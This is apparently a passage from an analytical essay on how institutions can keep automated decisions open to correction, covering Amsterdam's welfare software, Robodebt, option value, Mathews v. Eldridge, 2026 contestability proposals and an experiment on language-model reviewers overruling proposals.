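The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024. That year it set up a citizen panel for a different project, on image recognition in public spaces. The panel works with the developers throughout the project. In June 2026 the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences presented a handbook with a method for residents to contribute ideas and take part in decisions throughout a technology's development.

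Since July 2025 the city has used an algorithm to identify people who should get help. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, it analyses requests for relief from municipal taxes and picks out those that qualify, and an employee makes the final decision. It covers only people who have already applied, so it does not find the ones de Zwart had in mind. But if it overlooks someone who qualifies, an employee still has to decide the request, and nobody has to let an investigator into their home.

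## When keeping decisions open is worth its cost

Amsterdam could easily abandon Smart Check because caseworkers could resume the screening. Abandoning Horizon was harder for the Post Office, because branches across the country kept their accounts on it and courts had already convicted people based on its figures. Neither institution knew at the start how often its software would be wrong, so a great deal depended on how much each could still undo once it found out.

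### Choosing what people can correct

David Collingridge built a theory of decision-making on this problem in his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the passage that made him known. In it, he argues that people can still change a technology while it is new, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, changing it is slow and expensive.

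Collingridge advised assuming that some choices will turn out wrong, and favouring options whose mistakes people can find quickly and repair cheaply. He called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. When nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since their owners lose less if they fail. He studied nuclear power, tower blocks, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, which had long lead times, needed a lot of capital and depended on specialised infrastructure. Such projects bring economies of scale, so an option that is easy to correct may cost more to run.

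A programmer can often change a software rule in an afternoon, but much of the difficulty and expense of correcting an automated system comes from debts already collected, staff who have left and other organisations that have copied the result. An agency can limit both by starting with a few cases, storing the data behind each decision and keeping the old procedure running for a while.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge did not say how to identify the people a decision affects, or how they could influence it when others hold more power. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council but did not let the council change the model's target.

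### What it is worth to find out first

Economists had already put a value on keeping a choice open. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and separately Claude Henry, considered irreversible projects such as building on wild land. Arrow and Fisher concluded that when such a project may do harm, an efficient policy will generally restrict it to some extent.

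Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning in two periods. A planner can build now or wait. In the second period the planner learns what the land is worth built on (B) and what it is worth preserved (P). Building now commits the planner to B, whatever it turns out to be. Waiting lets the planner pick whichever is higher. Analysts often ignored this advantage by replacing the unknown values with their averages, as Fisher admits to having done too. The amount they missed is the option value:

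E[max(B, P)] − max(E[B], E[P]),

where E means the average over everything that might happen. It is never negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the values does at least as well on average as someone who has to choose beforehand.

The same calculation applies to a welfare agency with new software that flags people for benefit cuts. Suppose a rightful cut gains 30 units of value and a wrongful one loses 100. Nobody knows the software's error rate, but it is either 5% or 40%, with equal probability.

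| Error rate | Gain from rightful cuts | Loss from wrongful cuts | Result per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | +23.5 |
| 40% | 0.60 × 30 = 18 | 0.40 × 100 = 40 | −22 |

If the agency acts on every flag and never reviews the results, it gains an average of (23.5 − 22) / 2 = 0.75 per case. If it learns the error rate first and drops the software when the rate is 40%, it gains 23.5 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 11.75 per case before subtracting what it gives up to learn the rate. The difference of 11 is the option value, the most the agency should give up per case to learn the rate. For 10,000 cases that comes to 110,000, equal to the gain from about 3,700 rightful cuts.

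Finding out which error rate the software has can take only a few checks. If those are the only two possible rates, the agency could check 20 randomly chosen flags and drop the software if four or more are wrong. It would then have about a 1.6% chance of dropping the software if it is good, and the same chance of keeping it if it is bad. The expected gain would be about 11.4 a case, nearly as much as with perfect knowledge. But the checkers need evidence that the software did not use.

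### How the answer depends on the numbers

The OECD, discussing cost–benefit analysis, names three conditions under which keeping a decision open has an option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

Learning is useful only if it can change what the agency does. If the possible error rates were 5% and 15%, the software would be worth using either way, so learning the rate would not affect the decision to use it. Learning also doesn't help an agency that will not act on what it learns, as Robodebt showed. Fisher notes that, in the model, information has value only because the planner can still postpone the project, and waiting has value only because the planner learns.

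An agency that can repair its mistakes may not need to wait before using the software. Suppose that prompt repayment and an apology reduce the harm of a wrongful cut from 100 to 40. The software would then have a net benefit of 2 a case even at the 40% error rate, and the agency could start at once. But the agency can only repair the harm if it finds the people it has wronged. If it finds half of them, the average harm is 70, and software with a 40% error rate has a net loss of 10 a case. Learning first is then better than acting at once by 5 a case. An agency that relies on appeals will usually find far fewer than half.

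If the agency has to suspend all cuts while it learns, it forgoes the rightful ones too. In the original example, the pause could take up nine-tenths of the programme's life and still be better than acting without learning first, but only because acting that way is worth almost nothing. If the possible rates were 5% and 25%, acting on every case would yield 10.5, and a pause longer than about a tenth of the programme's life would lose more than it gained.

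Often the agency can avoid pausing by running the software silently alongside its existing procedure and checking the flags by hand, as Amsterdam did at first. A small trial can reveal facts that emerge only in real use, such as how many people fail to answer a letter. Fisher's model doesn't allow for small trials, because the planner either builds or does not. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when the decision-maker can choose how much to develop.

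The largest difficulty is that the public budget gains the 30 while a household loses the 100. An agency that ignored the household's loss would see a gain at either error rate and have no reason to find out which rate was true. That may be why so few of the institutions in these cases checked. Adding up gains and losses also lets savings elsewhere outweigh the harm to a family that did nothing wrong. Many people would object to software that wrongs four households in ten even if the total were positive.

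### Errors avoided against the cost of hearings

U.S. constitutional law has used a comparison of this kind since the Supreme Court decided *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain, and doctors later found that he had diabetes. In 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected medical reports and concluded that he had recovered. He wrote back that the agency had misdescribed his back condition and already had enough evidence of his disability. His benefits stopped after July. He could have had a hearing later and received the missed payments if he won, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped.

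The Court ruled against him by six votes to two. It said that judges must weigh three things: what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. As a rough formula, a safeguard is due when

(fall in the probability of error) × (harm from an error) > (extra cost per case).

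The justices put no numbers into such a formula. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had given welfare recipients a hearing before their payments stopped. The justices reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare payments, do not depend on poverty, so a mistaken stop would usually do less harm. Disability decisions also relied mostly on written medical reports, to which a hearing would add little. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the justices predicted that nearly everyone would ask for a hearing if payments continued until it took place, and that the money might then come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

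Those interim payments can determine whether hearings are worth their cost. In an invented example, an agency stops 1,000 people's benefits, 200 of them wrongly, and holding hearings first would catch 150 of the mistakes. If each unjustified interruption does $5,000 of harm that back pay cannot repair, the hearings prevent $750,000 of harm. They cost $200 each, or $200,000 in total. The agency also has to keep paying the 800 people who are no longer eligible $500 a month each until the hearings are held. If hearings take one month to arrange, those payments add $400,000, and the safeguard passes the test. If they take four months, the payments add $1.6 million and the safeguard fails, so an agency's own delay can defeat a claim to a hearing.

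The parties to the case also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. One side reported that 58.6% of appealed decisions had been reversed, and the other reported an overall reversal rate of 3.3%. The lower figure counted every decision that was never appealed as correct. Neither figure measured the error rate, for the same reasons that apply to Medicare denials. The Court called the figures relevant but not controlling, because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage. In one year, 30% to 40% of the appealed cases had involved a new medical examination.

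Justice Brennan dissented, joined by Justice Marshall. According to the study guide Casebriefs, he thought it speculative to say that losing these benefits caused only limited hardship. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the decision the same year in an article subtitled "Three Factors in Search of a Theory of Value". The three-factor test gives no reason to hold a hearing that would not change the outcome, although people may reasonably want to answer an accusation before an official acts on it.

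In *A Re-evaluation of Mathews v. Eldridge in Light of Administrative Shortcomings* (1989), Carolyn Kubitschek, a lawyer who had represented hundreds of claimants, accepted the Court's test but disputed the facts the Court had used in applying it. Kubitschek cited congressional studies in which two disability adjudicators working independently agreed on the same case only slightly more than one time in four, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's picture of routine medical evidence. The Court had also assumed that officials applied the law in good faith, but for long periods the Social Security Administration followed appeals court rulings only for the person who had won and treated everyone else as before. The Robodebt tribunals met the same response. In 1983 Congress passed a temporary law that let recipients keep their benefits until a judge had ruled, and it extended the law three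 times by 1988.

Kubitschek's second point matters well beyond disability claims. A hearing that exposes a faulty rule can do far more good than correcting one mistake, because the agency can then fix every case decided under that rule. An agency that applies each ruling only to the person who won loses that benefit, which makes its hearings seem not worth the expense.

### Objections to reopening decisions

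Finality matters because people rely on decisions. A family that has won a benefit needs to know that nobody will take it back years later, and a firm that has hired one applicant usually cannot hire the other as well. Robodebt, which reopened payments from years earlier, shows the harm an unlimited power to revise can do. A government that wants to reopen a settled decision against someone should therefore have to produce the evidence itself, within a short deadline, while people it wrongly refused can have longer to contest the decision. Where a third person has come to rely on the outcome, the institution can compensate the person it wronged instead of reversing the decision. For example, a nurse rejected because software misread their licence could get an interview for the next vacancy, and the person already hired would keep the job.

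Delay hurts whoever has to go without in the meantime, so the rules on interim payments matter as much as the appeal. The South African judge did not accept a wider appeal in place of better checks because of the delay. But paying first is not always right. A taxi platform with good evidence that a driver assaulted a passenger should suspend him at once and hear his side within days. In each case the institution should risk the mistake that does less harm and is easier to undo.

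People who understand how software decides can also adjust what they tell it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, concede this and add that people in privileged positions can do it most easily, so openness could widen inequality. The seriousness of the problem depends on what a challenge lets people change. A man makes the decision more accurate if he proves that a debt on his file belongs to somebody else, but not if he learns that the software favours annual salaries and merely rewords his payslip to show one. An institution can therefore allow factual corrections freely, since it can verify them, and be stricter about repeated tests of the model. Huang and Grote would limit the number of tests in any case, partly because outsiders could infer private information from them.

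Appeals favour people with time, confidence and a lawyer, who gain most if the institution corrects only the cases they bring. Checking other files for the same fault extends the benefit to everyone it affected. Sending cases to an outside reviewer automatically, as in Medicare Advantage, also removes a step at which people give up. Huang and Grote propose case workers who know the software and the law and can advise people on what to challenge, though they accept that this would cost money.

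Review can become a formality, especially when reviewers tend to defer to the software or to their employer. Mukundan and colleagues warn that completing the template in their own proposal for assessing AI systems provides no assurance by itself. An institution can test its reviewers with planted mistakes, as Uber could have done. If the reviewers miss the mistakes, the institution should change the review or spend the money on checking random samples instead.

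A broader objection is that individual rights are the wrong tool. American proposals have leaned towards audits and impact assessments, while the GDPR combines duties on organisations with rights for individuals. Huang and Grote describe critics who want independent institutions to establish that models are safe, as in medicine, or who want models assessed by their effects on society. Such controls can find faults that appeals miss, but good average results across the caseload would not have restored Walter Barry's food aid. Huang and Grote's main reply is that these alternatives give people no part in decisions about their own lives.

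Appeals and audits can support each other. If an agency records the reason for each successful appeal, its auditors can use those records to decide where to look, and an auditor who finds a pattern can identify the cases to reopen.

Critics also call it a double standard to demand so much of software when officials seldom have to justify their decisions in such detail. Mukundan and colleagues answer that human procedures need the same scrutiny, and Amsterdam's test of its own caseworkers supports this view.

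### What evidence should overturn a decision

None of this settles how strong a challenge must be to succeed. Three proposals from 2026 answer this differently, partly because they assign the work to different parties.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) holds decision-makers to their own principles. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so refusing someone who would have repaid is a mistake by its own standard. Nobody can observe in advance whether an applicant will repay, so the paper adds a weaker standard, which is whether the applicant's true data justified a refusal at the bank's chosen threshold.

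They show that the usual explanations of AI decisions rarely meet either standard. A common type, the counterfactual explanation, describes a change that would have altered the result, such as an income $5,000 higher. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chances. This may be a fault, but even then it shows only that the model goes wrong somewhere among applicants like her, and her own refusal could still be right.

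Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can do more. One is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, so they could have produced other models that are just as accurate overall but treat some individuals differently. Suppose 70 of 100 such models reject a loan applicant and 30 approve her. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 models are wrong about her, so the bank had at least a 30% chance of picking a model that got her case wrong. That is a good reason for someone to read her file, but hardly a reason to approve the loan, since most of the models still reject her. Agreement would not prove much either, because a hundred models trained to predict hospital costs could agree about every patient and all understate the needs of the same people.

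Wrong data is stronger evidence, provided that the correct data would have changed the result. To find out, the applicant needs the right to test the system with corrected facts. The third kind is evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating on the basis of software can submit handwritten notes and the essay's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who considers more evidence makes no more mistakes on average, as long as it weighs everything perfectly. Real reviewers do not weigh evidence perfectly, and people choose what to submit, so a cheat might send in a forged version history. The researchers acknowledge that their account fits cases where both sides want the right answer, and that it leaves open who should provide the evidence and mediate in other cases.

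Their definition helps the person challenging the decision. If an agency acts only when it is 90% sure of an overpayment, new evidence that lowers the probability to 60% should overturn the decision, even though an overpayment is still more likely than not. Barry only had to raise enough doubt that he was the man on the warrant, without proving where the real fugitive was.

Freiesleben and colleagues accept that all this would cost companies money, because they would have to train several models, open them to tests and read what people send in. They reply that an institution that cannot support challenges properly should perhaps not automate the decision. They also suggest that people arguably already have rights to this evidence under the GDPR, since it lets them state their point of view and provides that companies should correct inaccurate data. This reading goes further than the EU court's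 2025 ruling on credit scores.

Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence that should trigger a review from the evidence that should overturn a decision, and concentrate on the first. On their account, information is enough to trigger a review if it shows a serious possibility of error. In their example, a hospital's software rates a man named Yaojun as at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is sensible. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the reasoning does not apply to him. The explanation "you would be low-risk if you were not vegan" gives him a good argument only if he knows all this, which is why Huang and Grote want case workers.

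They also show how a company could comply with a duty to explain and still reveal nothing useful. Software might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a White woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a White man. Changing only her race or only her gender would not expose the problem. With five characteristics, each with one alternative, there are 31 combinations to check. A company that chooses which ones to report can leave out the awkward ones, so people must be able to ask their own questions. For plain errors in the data, such as an outdated debt on a mortgage application, Huang and Grote recommend the much simpler step of showing applicants what the bank has on file.

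Both proposals rely on the person the decision went against to start the challenge. Mukundan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the institution through a document called a Validity Case, which states what the institution claims to know about people and what evidence supports each claim. In their example, an employer uses a model that predicts who will stay in a job for a year, and managers read a low score as a sign of laziness. Even if the prediction is accurate among past employees, the employer would need separate evidence that it holds for all applicants, that people who leave are lazy, and that rejecting low scorers improves hiring.

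An assessor would then reach one of four findings. If a claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the evidence is too thin, the institution must find more, narrow the use or stop relying on the score. It may not count its own uncertainty against the person. If the evidence supports a limited use, only that use may go ahead. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend the use and reconsider past decisions.

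| | Freiesleben and colleagues | Huang and Grote | Mukundan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the evidence | The person, using data and access that the decision-maker provides | The person, with a case worker's help | The institution |
| What is enough | Disagreement between equally good models, wrong data, or new facts that change the result | Signs of a serious possibility of error | The institution's failure to support its claim |
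| What can change | The single decision | The single decision, after a review | The permitted use, and similar past decisions |

These proposals suit different stages and could work together. A low standard for starting a review adds little work if the reviewer can settle most cases quickly. During the review, the institution should have to show that its evidence still meets its threshold for acting. A duty to justify the system in advance would catch problems that nobody is in a position to complain about, such as a badly chosen target. Of the three, only the Validity Case routinely reaches beyond individual cases, but it also depends most on competent and independent assessors. Mukundan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether assessors would reach consistent conclusions or whether decisions would improve.

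### When an AI reviewer may overrule another AI

A reviewer who can correct mistakes can also spoil decisions that were right. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured both effects in an experiment with two open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each model reviewed a choice among seven invented policies. A policy was allowed only if it stayed within a set distance of what one protected person wanted. The best allowed policy was the one closest overall to the wishes of seven people.

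Ali gave the reviewer 96 such tasks in three versions. The proposal was correct in one version, broke the rule protecting the one person in another, and was allowed but second-best in the third. He then applied two decision rules to the same reviews. Under broad power, the reviewer's recommendation became the decision. Under an evidence requirement, the recommendation became the decision only if the reviewer gave correct figures showing that the proposal broke the rule and that the replacement did not. A program checked the figures.

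With broad power, each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct proposals with worse ones. The evidence requirement prevented all of these replacements and blocked none of the successful repairs of rule-breaking proposals. It also blocked every improvement to a second-best proposal, because such a proposal breaks no rule. The policy tasks had few such improvements to lose, but a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects within a budget, had many.

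| With broad power, out of 96 | Policies, Qwen | Policies, Mistral | Projects, Qwen | Projects, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals spoiled | 85 | 85 | 57 | 39 |
| Second-best proposals improved to the best | 2 | 6 | 49 | 84 |

The better rule therefore depends on how often the original proposals are right. For the project tasks, leaving aside proposals that break the rules, the evidence requirement with Qwen as reviewer gives more correct results if over 46% of proposals are already correct. With Mistral as reviewer, the threshold is 68%. For the policy tasks, the thresholds are about 2% and 7%. An institution that does not know its error rate cannot tell how much power to give its reviewers, whether human or software.

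Ali also tested whether better instructions would solve the problem. The new instructions let the reviewer keep a proposal, replace it or pass it on as uncertain. Qwen now spoiled none of the 48 correct proposals, but it also kept every second-best proposal and 19 of the 48 that broke the rules. Mistral replaced and spoiled all 48 correct proposals. Neither model passed on a single case. The same instructions made Qwen change too few proposals but did not have that effect on Mistral, so an institution would have to test its own reviewer rather than rely on wording that worked elsewhere.

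The experiment used two small models, much weaker than the best of late 2026, on artificial tasks with seven options and a known right answer, which real disputes seldom have. When Ali let a model write the proposals, the same model played both roles, so its mistakes in the two roles may have coincided. The rule itself implies that an evidence requirement protects correct proposals, so the experiment adds only the size of the effect.

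Ali's last caution also applies to people. A requirement of this kind protects whatever its designers thought to include. If they left something out, as South Africa's rule on appeals left out new evidence, the requirement will reliably preserve the resulting mistakes.
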